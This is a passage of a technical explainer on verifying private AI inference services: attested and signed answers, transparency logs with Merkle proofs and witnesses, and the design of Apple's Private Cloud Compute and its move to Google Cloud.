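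Meta uses such a chain within its own service. The phone checks only the first server, and the program on that server checks the machines that run the model. The user can rely on the second check because the code that performs it is covered by the first server's measurements.

A user could also encrypt the prompt directly to the inference server so that the gateway cannot read it. The gateway would still need some readable information, such as the model's name, to route the request. The protocol therefore has to keep that information separate from the encrypted prompt and prevent the gateway from altering the information.

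### Showing a signed answer to someone else

If the AI arbitrator from the previous section rules for the supplier and the buyer refuses to pay, the supplier may take the verdict to court. The judge, who had no part in the original connection, would then have to decide whether the verdict is authentic.

A recording of the TLS connection would not prove that the verdict is genuine, because both ends hold the same encryption keys and the supplier could have written a false verdict and encrypted it afterwards. A signature is better evidence if only the CVM has the private key. The judge's expert can check the signature on the verdict, find the hash of the public key in the attestation report, and compare the report's measurements with the program that both parties agreed on.

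The date is harder to establish. The supplier could tell that the report was fresh because it contained a random number the supplier had just chosen, but the judge cannot tell when the supplier chose it. If the CVM's key leaked a month later, someone could have used it to sign a false verdict and pair it with an old report. An independent timestamp on the signed verdict would show that the verdict existed before the leak.

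The signature must also cover the client's original request and the AI provider's original answer. If a gateway rewrites requests or answers, its attestation and signature prove only that the gateway's program ran, according to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, not that the provider received the client's exact request or that the client received the provider's exact answer. The provider can sign its answers itself, which exposes later changes by a gateway, but without attestation that signature identifies the provider and not the software that produced the answer.

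WhatsApp lets users export a record of their requests, the responses and the servers' attestation reports. An outsider can verify the attestation reports and the log provider's signatures in it. But the key fields that Meta lists do not include a server's signature on the response, so the outsider has to trust that nobody edited the text on the phone.

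## How public logs expose changes in server software

A client can verify the hash of the software that will process its prompt by checking an attestation report and tying it to its connection. These checks don't show whether anyone has examined that software or whether other users get the same version. For example, a government could order a provider to eavesdrop on one journalist. The provider could build a second version of its server program that copies every prompt, sign it like any other release, add its hash to the reference values, and send only the journalist's requests to a server running that version. The attestation would be genuine, the measurements would match, and the answers would look normal.

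In principle, the journalist could download the source code, review it, compile it and compare the hashes before each conversation. That would take a team of experts, who would have to repeat the work for every update. Many cloud services update weekly, and some updates fix security holes and can't wait for a review.

A user's device sends data only to servers running software listed in a public transparency log, so a provider that wanted to eavesdrop would have to list the eavesdropping version where others could find it.

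### From website certificates to server code

Websites had a similar problem. Browsers trust hundreds of certificate authorities, and any of them can vouch for any site's key. A dishonest or hacked authority could give an attacker a false certificate for a bank, and the bank might never find out. Google launched Certificate Transparency in 2013 to make such certificates visible. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, describes how it works today:

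1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a preliminary version to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the final certificate. Browsers require at least two, from different logs.
4. Monitors, which are services that read the logs, alert website owners to new certificates in their names.

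The logs exposed several rogue certificates from Symantec, then a certificate authority. But browsers don't check whether a certificate was actually added to the log, partly because asking about each one would reveal which sites a person visits. A log operator that colludes with an authority can sign a timestamp promising to add a certificate, then leave it out. Treitz analysed the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks, and found that the protocol reliably identifies a dishonest authority only if the log operators are honest.

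Chrome partly makes up for this with spot checks. Users who opt in send Google a random sample of the certificates they encounter, and Google looks for them in the logs. If Chrome checks each certificate with probability *p*, and an attacker shows false certificates to these users *n* times, the chance of detection is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If *p* were 1%, an attacker who used 300 false certificates would have a 95% chance of being detected, but one who used five would have only a 5% chance. Spot checks therefore do little to protect a single targeted journalist.

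Newer logs replace the promise with a proof that the entry is already in the log. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* gives the example of the Go Checksum Database, in which Google records a hash for each version of the software packages that Go programmers download. Go's download tool checks the proof for every package. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* also recommends proofs over promises for attested servers, where a release can wait until the log has added it.

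Several companies now log server code in this way. Apple does so for Private Cloud Compute. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system whose clients encrypt their data only after checking that the key server's software is in a public log. Microsoft runs a log called Signing Transparency for its own services. In Microsoft's example for a program in an Intel SGX enclave, an entry holds the source code version, the build number, the enclave's measurements and the hash of the program file. The log returns a signed receipt proving that it contains the entry. The running service also reports its measurements, so an auditor can match it to its entry.

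### A log of eight releases

If a log were a plain list, a phone would have to download all of it to check one entry. Logs avoid this with a hash tree, the structure that Tinfoil uses for model weights, but with a software release in place of each block of data. A log of eight releases looks like this:

```
                      1–8 (root)
                 /                  \
              1–4                    5–8
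            /     \                /     \
         1–2       3–4          5–6       7–8
        /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
       1     2   3     4      5     6   7     8
```

Each number in the bottom row stands for the hash of one entry. Each position above that row holds the hash of the two hashes below it, so the root depends on all eight releases and their order. *RFC 9162*, the current specification of Certificate Transparency, also puts one byte in front of each entry and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them. This stops an attacker from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

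Suppose a server attests that it is running the third release. The user's device hashes the third entry itself and receives an inclusion proof with three more hashes: the fourth entry, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. It then works its way up to the root:

$$h_{3\text{-}4} = H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)$$

$$h_{1\text{-}4} = H(h_{1\text{-}2} \,\|\, h_{3\text{-}4})$$

$$h_{1\text{-}8} = H(h_{1\text{-}4} \,\|\, h_{5\text{-}8})$$

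If the result equals the log's published root, the third release is in the log. To get the same root from an unlisted release, the provider would have to break the hash function.

Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, those hashes take up 640 bytes, while a list of all the entries' hashes would take up 32 megabytes.

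A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the device saved the root when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The saved root is the hash of entries 1–4, which is still part of the larger tree, so the operator has to supply only the hash of entries 5–8. The device combines the two hashes and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered or deleted the second release after the device saved the root, the result would not match.

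Other sizes take a few more hashes. A log that grows from three entries to eight needs four, because the old root combined the hash of entries 1–2 with the hash of entry 3, and that combination does not appear in the new tree. The operator sends those two hashes so that the device can rebuild the old root, then the hashes of entry 4 and entries 5–8 so that it can build the new one. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof never needs more than 21 hashes.

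### Signed heads and split views

The device checks both proofs against a root, so it needs a root that the operator can't later disown. The operator therefore regularly signs a log head (also called a checkpoint), which contains the root and the number of entries in the log. If someone finds two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots, the signatures prove that the operator has kept two versions of the log.

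An operator might deceive the journalist with a split view, which means showing the journalist's device a different version of the log from the public one. The eighth entry is an ordinary release in the public version, but in the device's version it is the program that copies prompts. Inclusion and consistency proofs work in both versions because each is a valid log that only grows. The device therefore accepts the malicious program, and researchers who read the public log never see it. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their specification doesn't prevent split views and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

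The journalist could expose the split view by reading out the root to a researcher over the phone. Automating the comparison is harder. *Fortress* (2026) points out that if users compare roots through the server they are auditing, the server can change their messages so that the roots appear to match. Users could sign the messages, but they would need each other's real keys. Those keys usually come from a directory run by the same server, which users can't trust without a transparency log.

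Browsers have no standard way to contact one another, and a scheme that passed log heads along through websites has fallen out of use. Treitz modelled a simpler arrangement, in which users send the heads they receive to a monitor. The monitor could catch a log that showed different versions to different users, but it couldn't always tell whether a certificate authority had also cheated, because a head doesn't contain the certificates. The journalist would likewise need to keep the server's attestation report, since the head alone wouldn't show which program had received the prompts.

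### Witnesses

A witness is an independent service that does the comparison for everyone. It stores the last head it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new head, the witness adds its own signature only if the consistency proof shows that the new log extends the old one. The user's device accepts a head only if enough witnesses have signed it. A witness that had signed the head of the public eight-entry log would not sign the journalist's version.

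Witnesses take few resources to run because they store only one head per log. They don't read the entries, so the same witness can serve logs of certificates, phone software and server code. Valsorda added witnesses to a small demonstration log of encryption keys, and the log requires signatures from two of three. Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad and Valsorda's company, Geomys, run one each. Collecting the signatures takes less than a second.

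The number of signatures matters because users and monitors must rely on at least one witness in common. Otherwise, as a post on the Sigsum mailing list explains, the operator could show one log to the users' witnesses and another to the monitors' witnesses without anyone noticing. If there are *N* witnesses, users require *q* signatures and monitors require *m*, an overlap is certain only when

$$q + m > N$$

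In Valsorda's example, a log has ten witnesses and its users require three signatures, so monitors must regularly see signatures from at least eight witnesses.

The witnesses in the overlap also have to be honest. Geomys runs both the demonstration log and one of its three witnesses. If Geomys were dishonest, it could show one version of the log to Google's witness and another to Mullvad's, then sign both with its own witness, giving each version the two signatures it needs. Requiring signatures from both outside witnesses would prevent this, but then the log could not publish new heads whenever either was offline.

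Independent witnesses are still scarce. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians have installed 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small open-source machines built for witnessing logs. TrustFabric backs all of them, so they add less independence than 15 witnesses backed by separate organisations would. In the post, Transparency.dev calls for more organisations to take part. In April 2026, it was still preparing its own witness for regular use.

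An operator can also restrict the log's signing key to approved log software. Sachde (2024), in *Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing*, proposes using attestation for this, and Microsoft says that the key for its log never leaves a protected enclave. Sachde warns that an operator could still get a signature for an entry and then restore an older copy of the database that lacks the entry. Sachde also argues that breaking such a scheme would require the log operator to collude with the cloud provider and the chip maker. But Microsoft is both the log operator and the cloud provider, and a flaw in the protected hardware could affect both the log and the services it records, whereas outside witnesses would not depend on Microsoft or that hardware.

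### Whether a permanent record deters misconduct

Microsoft researchers argued for logs of server code in *Communications of the ACM*. They note that users can't review all the software in advance and that reviewers miss serious flaws for years. But if users send data only to logged software, a provider that wants to run a malicious version has to leave a permanent, signed record of it. An auditor could find the record at any time and would have evidence of who was responsible. A few auditors could protect everyone because all users share one log. The researchers think the risk of exposure will deter most providers.

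The prototype could register 1,550 entries per second, so capacity is unlikely to be an obstacle. Microsoft's Signing Transparency runs on the same platform.

Deterrence also needs a penalty. Browser makers have removed certificate authorities that broke the rules from their trusted lists, which leaves those authorities with little to sell. AI services have no comparable gatekeeper, and the company that runs the servers often also writes the app that checks the log. Punishment would have to come from customers, courts or the press. That threat would not deter an intruder who had stolen the provider's signing key, though the provider could still notice a release in the log that it had not made.

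Even when a log exposes a harmful change, it does so after the harm is done. A certificate authority can revoke a false certificate, but nobody can recall a prompt that a server has copied. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares logs to security cameras in a shop. A guard watching the screens can stop a thief at the door, but a recording viewed a month later can only help identify the thief.

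Providers could publish each release some time before using it. Cloud companies can currently replace the firmware they supply for CVMs without notice, and deeglaze wants them to publish it in advance. But a waiting period would delay urgent security fixes. As a compromise, the *Transparency Framework* suggests that the provider deploy the release at once and commit in the log entry to an outside review by a certain date. Anyone can then see whether the provider missed the date. Apple similarly sets itself a deadline for publishing the software in its log.

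A log is also useless if nobody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used Cloudflare service. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the company learned of them from outside reports and has no evidence that anyone misused them. Chrome and Firefox did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft did. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* reports that Cloudflare, which runs certificate logs itself, admitted it had not monitored them properly. Sachde notes that in an earlier case, misconduct involving a log of the Chinese company WoSign came to light only after a year.

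The reader of a log must also be able to recognise a bad entry. Who can do this depends on what the entries contain, as Transparency.dev shows with examples from existing logs.

| Log | What an entry contains | Who can recognise a bad entry |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | A website's certificate | The website's owner |
| Go Checksum Database | A package's name, version and hash | Anyone who finds two hashes for one version |
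| Firmware for USB Armory, a small computer | Source version, build tools and hash of the binary | Anyone who rebuilds the binary and gets a different hash |

If a log of server code contains only hashes, the provider may be the only one who can tell whether an entry is bad. The release that eavesdrops on the journalist would look like any other entry. An outsider might be suspicious of an odd release date or a repeated version number, but could not tell what the program does.

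Anyone checking the entries must also download all of them, because a search service run by the operator could leave some out. This is a lot of work for certificates, because authorities issue tens of millions a day, but an inference service that updates weekly would add only about 50 releases a year.

### Old releases and delayed updates

An inclusion proof shows that a release is in the log, not that it is the latest one. Old releases, including those with known security holes, stay in the log permanently. A malicious host could therefore start an outdated version and attack it through a flaw that the provider has since fixed, and the user's device would still get a valid proof.

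The Microsoft researchers describe two ways to stop an attacker from using an outdated release. Entries can expire unless the provider renews them, or the log can issue a daily receipt showing that no newer release has replaced the one in use. With the second method, an attacker can use a replaced release for at most a day. Entries in Microsoft's log also carry a security version number that only goes up, so a client can reject any release whose number is below a minimum.

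The operator could also keep giving monitors an old log head, which is genuine but lacks the latest entries. Valsorda's first version of the monitoring tool did not detect this, but a later version checks the dates on the witnesses' signatures. The *Transparency Framework* describes a similar attack in which an attacker delays updates for selected internet addresses, so that some users stay on a bad release while others get a good one. Both releases are in the log, so the log's proofs can't reveal the difference in timing.

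### Hashes, binaries, source code and reviews

Some logs contain only hashes because nobody can remove an entry, and a log that accepts arbitrary data might end up with private information or illegal material in it. Valsorda's demonstration log records hashes of users' keys and keeps the keys themselves in an ordinary database. Valsorda warns that if the operator loses a key, monitors can't distinguish the loss from a refusal to hand over a malicious one. Auditors face the same problem when a provider has logged the hash of a server program and says it no longer has the file. The Microsoft researchers suggest that the log could refuse an entry unless the provider has deposited the files with someone else.

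Outsiders who have the binary can confirm its hash and test it, or use a disassembler to turn its machine code into more readable instructions. deeglaze calls this work "time-consuming and error-prone". A back door that takes three lines of source code may be very hard to find among millions of machine instructions.

Source code is much easier to review than a binary, but the review applies to the binary only if a reproducible build or a trusted build service connects the two. Published code can still be unsafe. The *Transparency Framework* cites Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two serious flaws in open-source software with large communities. It therefore asks reviewers to sign their findings and publish them in a log, so that users can see who examined a release and hold the reviewer responsible for the assessment.

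The framework has three levels, which differ in who reviews the software. Each level keeps the provider's own reviewers from the first.

| Level | Who reviews | Who can see the source code | What goes in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider's own staff | The provider | A signed approval of the binary's hash |
| 2 | Outside experts chosen by the provider | The provider and these experts | The approval and the experts' signed reviews |
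| 3 | Anyone | Everyone | The approval and signed reviews from the public |

Publishing the binary gives outsiders something to test when a provider won't release the source, though it isn't a level of its own. At level 1, users have to take the provider's word that the software is safe, but the provider can't give one user a secret version without leaving a trace, as long as everyone sees the same log entries. At levels 2 and 3, users have to consider the reviewers' findings, because a signed review might report a serious flaw. Reviewers can also add warnings after a release, so a device that checked the log once has to check it again.

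A provider can use different levels for different components, for example by publishing the code that handles prompts and showing the firmware only to chosen experts. The framework leaves out the hardware itself. A chip maker can publish a design, but outsiders have no practical way to confirm that the chip in a particular server follows it.

The framework's developers also tested how the levels affect people's willingness to share data. They recruited 817 people without specialist knowledge to rate imaginary assistant apps and analysed the answers of 758. One group saw a short explanation, and the other saw a video about a minute longer. Both groups were least comfortable with apps that nobody had reviewed. The first group was most comfortable with review by outside experts, while the second preferred public source code. In the first group, 18% wrongly believed that reviewers could see or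 alter users' personal data, compared with 6% in the second.

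## How Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles a request

Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's attested and publicly logged server system, handles the Apple Intelligence tasks that need a larger AI model than the user's device can run. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested which tasks a Mac sends to PCC. The Mac handled proofreading and image generation locally but used PCC to summarise an email or turn a text into a table. The device makes this choice in the background, and users have no setting that restricts it to local models.

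Each server in the system is called a PCC node. The original nodes use Apple chips and run a reduced, hardened version of iOS and macOS. The newer nodes on Google Cloud have to meet the same requirements with different hardware.

### Five requirements

Apple designed PCC to meet five requirements:

1. A node uses a person's data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards, even for debugging.
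2. Technical barriers enforce the guarantees, which can't depend on outside components such as load balancers.
3. Apple's engineers have no special access that would let them get around the guarantees, even during an outage.
4. Nobody can attack one chosen user without attacking the whole system.
5. Researchers can verify the guarantees and confirm that Apple's servers run the software they examined.

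The first requirement depends on the others. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can make a server delete data it has read. The software on the node has to do that, so users need assurance about that software and about anyone who could interfere with it.

### From the phone to the node

Suppose a user asks an iPhone to summarise a letter from a doctor. The request goes through these steps:

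1. The phone proves to an Apple identity service that it may use PCC, and receives a long-lived token.
2. Through a relay run by another company, the phone presents this token to a second Apple service and receives a batch of one-time tokens. It can reuse the long-lived token and draw on the batch for later requests.
3. The phone asks for candidate nodes, and Apple's load balancer returns a subset that are likely to be free.
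4. The phone checks each candidate's certificate and attestation, and rejects any node whose software is not in the transparency log.
5. The phone encrypts the request, including the letter, with a fresh key. It then encrypts that key separately for each node it has accepted.
6. The ciphertext travels through the relay with a one-time token attached. Apple's gateway checks the token and passes the request on.
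7. A node decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.

The tokens let Apple limit use of the service without learning who is using it. They rely on blind signatures, in which the signer never sees what it signs. Cloudflare's *privacy pass protocol* describes the general method: the client masks a token, the issuer signs the masked version, and the client removes the mask. PCC uses the RSA signature scheme. Let *N* and *e* be Apple's public key, *d* its private key, *t* the token and *r* a random number that the phone keeps secret. The phone sends *H*(*t*)·*r*ᵉ, and Apple signs it by raising it to the power *d*:

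$$\left(H(t)\, r^{e}\right)^{d} \equiv H(t)^{d}\, r \pmod N$$

The phone divides by *r* and is left with *H*(*t*)ᵈ, a valid signature on the token. When the token comes back with a request, Apple can check the signature but can't match the token to the phone that obtained it. Dittmar and colleagues could use one long-lived token to get enough one-time tokens for about 1,000 requests a day. They also found that Apple's servers skipped some of the documented token checks.

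The relay sees the phone's network address but can't decrypt the traffic, which it forwards to Apple without the address. The essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* names Fastly and Cloudflare as the relay operators and warns that either could collude with Apple to identify users. Apple's gateway could also recognise a person's requests by giving that person a unique encryption key, so Apple publishes the gateway's keys in its transparency log.

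When a task needs several nodes, the first node checks the others' attestations on the phone's behalf, much as Meta's first server does for WhatsApp.

### Why an attacker can't choose the victim

In a traditional cloud service, each application server often has a password for the whole user database, so an attacker who breaks into one server can read anyone's data. A PCC node has access only to the requests that reach it. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might break into a node, and tries to stop that attacker from directing a particular person's requests there.

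The load balancer receives only the information it needs for routing, such as which model the request is for. It doesn't receive the user's name, network address or prompt, so it can't selectively send one person's requests to a compromised node. To pick out a user by network address, an attacker would have to compromise the relay as well as the load balancer.

Encrypting to a subset of nodes also limits what a captured node can read. If there are *n* nodes, the phone encrypts each request to *k* of them, and the load balancer spreads requests evenly, the chance that at least one of a user's *m* requests is readable by the captured node is

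$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^{m}$$

With 1,000 nodes and ten candidates per request, for example, a bad node could decrypt 1% of requests. A user who sent 100 requests would have a 63% chance that the node could decrypt at least one. The actual exposure would be lower, because usually only one of the ten candidates receives the request. Frequent users could therefore still reach a bad node, but an attacker would have to wait for a chosen victim's request to arrive there by chance. The attacker would then have to recognise the victim from the text, which would be easy with a letter that includes the patient's name.

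An attacker who controls both a node and the load balancer could put that node in every set of candidates. Apple argues that a statistical audit would show the node appearing too often. Trail of Bits doubts this in *PCC* (2024), its assessment of Apple's announcement, because the attacker could also falsify the statistics unless the auditors measured network traffic themselves.

### What a node can run

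The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips, protects the keys that decrypt requests so that nobody can copy those keys off the node. Secure Boot, which iPhones also use, lets the node start only with software that Apple has signed.

Once the node has started, it runs only programs whose hashes are on an approved list called the trust cache. Apple signs the list and approves it for that particular node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can change it while the node is running. If an intruder copied a spying program onto the node, the program would not start because its hash would not be on the list. The node also blocks programs from generating new machine code as they run, although doing so is a common way to speed up AI software. Trail of Bits notes that the compilers that do this have long been a source of serious security holes.

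An attacker could still exploit a flaw in an approved program. To reduce this risk, Apple wrote the parts that control inference in Swift, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, and runs the first processing of each request in a separate area of memory. Trail of Bits expects the GPU code to be in Metal, Apple's GPU programming framework, which lacks Swift's protection against memory errors.

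Model weights are data, so a list of approved programs would not cover them. Apple protects both code and models with the mechanism behind the Signed System Volume, which secures a Mac's operating system files with a tree of hashes. As with Tinfoil's tree, nobody can swap the model file unnoticed. But Apple's server models are not public, so outsiders have no independent copy to compare them with.

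Apple can send settings and assets to a node without restarting it, according to the contents page of its Security Guide, which ConductAtlas recorded in 2026. A researcher who has read every program on the node must still work out what these settings can change.

### Keeping data from leaving or lingering

PCC nodes have no remote login and no debugging tools. Apple (2026) describes a further barrier, called Restricted Execution Mode, in a report on how it prepares the hardware. A node enters this mode before it handles user data, and from then on it runs only processes that have a policy for the mode.

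Engineers still need to know when a node is failing, so certain logs and measurements can leave it. Apple defines their format in advance and reviews them for user data. When Apple announced PCC, Trail of Bits said researchers couldn't judge this safeguard without knowing exactly what the logs contained. Apple later published the source code of the program that filters the logs.

The inference program deletes a request's data after answering it. Apple also periodically replaces the memory areas that held user data, in case something was left behind. The Secure Enclave creates new random encryption keys for the node's data volume at every restart and doesn't store the old ones, so anything a program saved there by mistake is readable only until the next restart.

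Newer features complicate the promise to delete everything after each response. The Guide now has a chapter on conversations that keep a limited amount of data between requests over a persistent connection. In these conversations, a user needs to know when the conversation's data is deleted, not just when each response ends.

### Inspecting and certifying the hardware

All these software checks assume that the node is a genuine, unmodified Apple server. Apple starts checking this at the factory, where it records each server's components and takes high-resolution images of them, then seals the server and activates a switch that detects if it is opened. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, the images include X-ray and optical scans of the circuit boards, which software compares with reference images. Apple keeps the scans permanently and later repeats the process on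 a sample of nodes in use.

Apple inspects the servers again when they reach the data centre. Several of its teams compare data from independent sources, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process. Nodes then go through a certificate ceremony, which can cover thousands of them at once:

1. Staff confirm that they are using an approved version of the ceremony software.
2. The software runs five checks on each node. As part of the ceremony, it also compares the node's measurements with approved values from the transparency log.
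3. If a node passes every check, Apple's offline certificate authority signs a certificate for a key that originates in the node's Secure Enclave. Members of three separate Apple teams must take part.
4. The software checks that the devices holding the authority's signing keys have issued no certificates outside a ceremony.

The user's phone rejects nodes without a valid certificate. The ceremony that issues these certificates is therefore as important as the attestation, because the phone could accept an ordinary computer as a node if a certificate were issued for a key outside a Secure Enclave.

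The scans should be good at finding a chip added to a board. They are unlikely to reveal a back door in the design of Apple's own processor, because the reference images would show the same design. Apple keeps some nodes in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and relies on those companies for physical security there.

### What the log contains and what the phone checks

The main entries in Apple's log represent software releases. Apple builds each entry from an Image4 ticket, the signed list that Secure Boot uses to approve software. Apple approves software separately for each node, so it must first convert the ticket to a standard form. Otherwise, two nodes with identical software might not match the same entry.

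The phone compares a node's measurements with the log. A match covers all the code on the node because the code-signing rules keep unlisted programs from running. Users can inspect records of these checks in the Apple Intelligence Report on their devices.

Apple publishes the operating system, applications and other programs in each release for researchers, who can compare the files with the log. The images include the Secure Enclave's firmware and the boot program in unencrypted form, a first for an Apple platform. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also announced source code for selected components, including those that create and check attestations. Dittmar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't rebuild the binaries from source and compare hashes. The binaries also lack symbols, the names programmers give to parts of their code, which makes them harder to read.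 Researchers therefore have to reverse-engineer the binaries to find out what a node does.

### Software that runs before anyone can inspect it

Apple publishes a release's files within 90 days of logging it or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. The phone requires the release to be in the log, but the files don't have to be available for download yet.

Suppose Apple logs a release on 1 March and starts using it the same day. If no related update comes out, Apple could wait until 30 May to publish the files. The release could process three months of medical letters and work emails before outsiders could read its code. If Apple replaced releases often enough, it could retire some before publishing their files.

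Users can't review the software during the delay, but the log still deters abuse. Apple has already committed to the hashes, so it can't run a program that copies prompts and later publish a harmless one in its place.

The link to software updates suggests Apple wants to avoid revealing new features or security fixes early. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) cites the current Guide as allowing the delay for some binaries under specified circumstances, so the delay may not apply to every release. A phone could protect a cautious user by refusing nodes that run unpublished releases, but that user might lose access to PCC whenever all available nodes ran one.

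### A PCC node on a Mac

In October 2024, Apple released the Virtual Research Environment (VRE), which runs the node's software in a virtual machine on an Apple silicon Mac with at least 16 GB of memory. Researchers can use it to list the releases in the log, check that the log only grows, download a release and start it. They can then send it requests and watch how it handles them.

| | PCC node | Virtual Research Environment |
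|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's custom server | An ordinary Mac |
| Secure Enclave | A physical processor | A virtual copy |
| Boot process and kernel | Production versions | Adapted to run in a virtual machine |
| Programs above the kernel | Production versions | Identical, unless the researcher changes them |
| GPU | Direct use of Apple's chip | Access through macOS |
| Models | Apple's production models | Demonstration models |
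| Debugging | Not available | Available |

The VRE is well suited to finding a program that fails to delete a prompt, because it handles requests with the same programs as a real node. A researcher can pause them, read their memory and even replace one to see whether the others detect the change. But the VRE can't reveal a fault in the physical Secure Enclave or in the way Apple's load balancer picks nodes. Attestation has to show that the software in the data centre matches the software the researcher tested on the Mac.

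Apple also offers bounties of up to $1 million for a remote attack that can run any code with any privileges on a node, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged position on the network.

### One company in every role

Apple designs the chips, certifies the nodes, signs the software, runs the log and writes the phone software that checks everything. Trail of Bits concluded that attestation offers users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". The system is much better protected against a thief or a rogue engineer than against Apple acting as a company, whether by choice or under a government order.

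| Apple's role | What a dishonest Apple could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies nodes | Certify an ordinary computer that fakes its attestation | The three-team ceremony, and the outside observer of the hardware checks |
| Signs server software | Hide a back door in a logged release | Researchers who take the published binaries apart |
| Runs the log | Show one user a different log | Comparison of the log with other people's copies |
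| Writes the phone's software | Send one phone an update that skips the checks | Researchers who examine that particular phone |

Apple argues that misconduct would be hard to hide. A bad release has to appear in a log that anyone can read, and identity, address and request are kept separate, so Apple's servers handle data without identifying whose it is. This argument is good for a back door that affects everyone but weaker for an attack on a single phone, because researchers would probably never see the altered software.

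Independent witnesses would make it harder to show one user a different log. In a Hacker News discussion of the VRE's release, *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a commenter asked Apple to add witness signatures. But witnesses would not help with a false node certificate or an altered phone, since neither requires a change to the log.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* stresses that Apple keeps complete control of PCC's software and that its devices trust only software it has approved. Apple presents this as protection for users whose requests go to Google's data centres. This control also means that an outside reviewer can publish a warning about a software release but can't stop devices from accepting it.

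An iPhone user already depends on Apple to some extent, because the phone's operating system can read the doctor's letter before PCC is involved, and a dishonest Apple could copy it there. PCC therefore adds less new risk for this user than a service from an unfamiliar company would. But it moves data from many phones into shared servers, where a single mistake or break-in can affect many people. In *The future of Siri*, the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that a more capable Siri would need "context", which he describes as deeply private data from all of a person's apps.

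Dittmar and colleagues tested part of the system without relying on Apple's account of it. They reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone and confirmed that it used the PCC protocol. They also found that the model's answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with the server deleting prompts, but a server could store every prompt without letting it influence later answers.

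Husain and Nguyen tested this possibility with a small imitation of PCC. They focused on Apple Reference Image, a feature introduced in September 2026 that sends raw photographs to PCC to certify that an iPhone camera took them. Their imitation had two servers, both with measurements in a log. One processed photographs and kept nothing. The other did the same work but also saved a gradient, a set of numbers that AI developers use to train a model. The client accepted both servers, and they returned identical files for all 27 test photographs.

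The saved gradient was only about 48 kilobytes, but it contained the picture. For one neuron in the first layer of the researchers' network, the gradient of the weights, ∇*w*, equals the gradient of the bias, ∇*b*, multiplied by the input *x*. Dividing one by the other gives back the input:

$$x = \frac{\nabla w}{\nabla b}$$

From this, the researchers recovered a 64-by-64-pixel version of each photograph almost perfectly. The method works only under narrow conditions. The test servers were ordinary containers without PCC's limits on storage and logging, so the experiment is not evidence that Apple keeps photographs. On a real node, the saved file would become unreadable at the next restart, so the program would have to send the data out before then to preserve it. Apple could approve a release with weaker limits, but researchers could find the change in the published binaries. Husain and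 Nguyen want independent reviewers to verify what each PCC program can store and transmit, instead of inferring its behaviour from its presence in the log.

Independent assessments of the design are mostly favourable. Trail of Bits called its conventional security excellent but warned that any future use of PCC to train models would conflict with the promise to retain nothing. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* rates Apple's system as further along than Google's and Meta's, partly because of its hardware inspections and the VRE, but does not consider any of the three fully verifiable.

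## Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud and services from other providers

On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that it would run some Private Cloud Compute (PCC) requests in Google's data centres, on servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple has to meet the same five requirements there, although other companies, including Google, make the hardware.

Apple built its newest models with the technology behind Google's Gemini family. It uses Google Cloud for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use, and still runs PCC on its own nodes. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect, who thinks Apple needed Google's computing capacity and designed the privacy protections to make that dependence acceptable. Even if Sandhu is right about the motive, it doesn't affect whether the protections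 work. According to InfoQ, Apple and Google have not disclosed how much capacity Apple rents or in which regions.

### Why Apple also attests the host

*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Google's account of the project, describes the hardware. Intel's TDX isolates the confidential virtual machine (CVM), and an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU in confidential mode runs the model. Titan, a security chip Google designs and installs across its servers, is the root of trust for the boot process and the hardware platform.

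Confidential computing normally treats the host as a possible attacker and leaves it out of the trusted computing base. Apple includes the host's firmware and operating system, so users depend on more software. The host shares a processor with the CVM, and a malicious program there might infer secrets from side channels such as the timing of operations, which memory encryption does not prevent. Apple therefore requires that outsiders can verify the host and that no administrator has privileged access to it, the same rules it applies to the software inside the CVM. This adds a second barrier, because an attacker would have to get a spying program onto the host before trying to exploit a side channel.

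Apple and Google developed open-source host software for running Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud. This layer should be easier to review there than on Apple's own nodes, where researchers get most of the system only as binaries.

### The hardware ledger and the two-vendor rule

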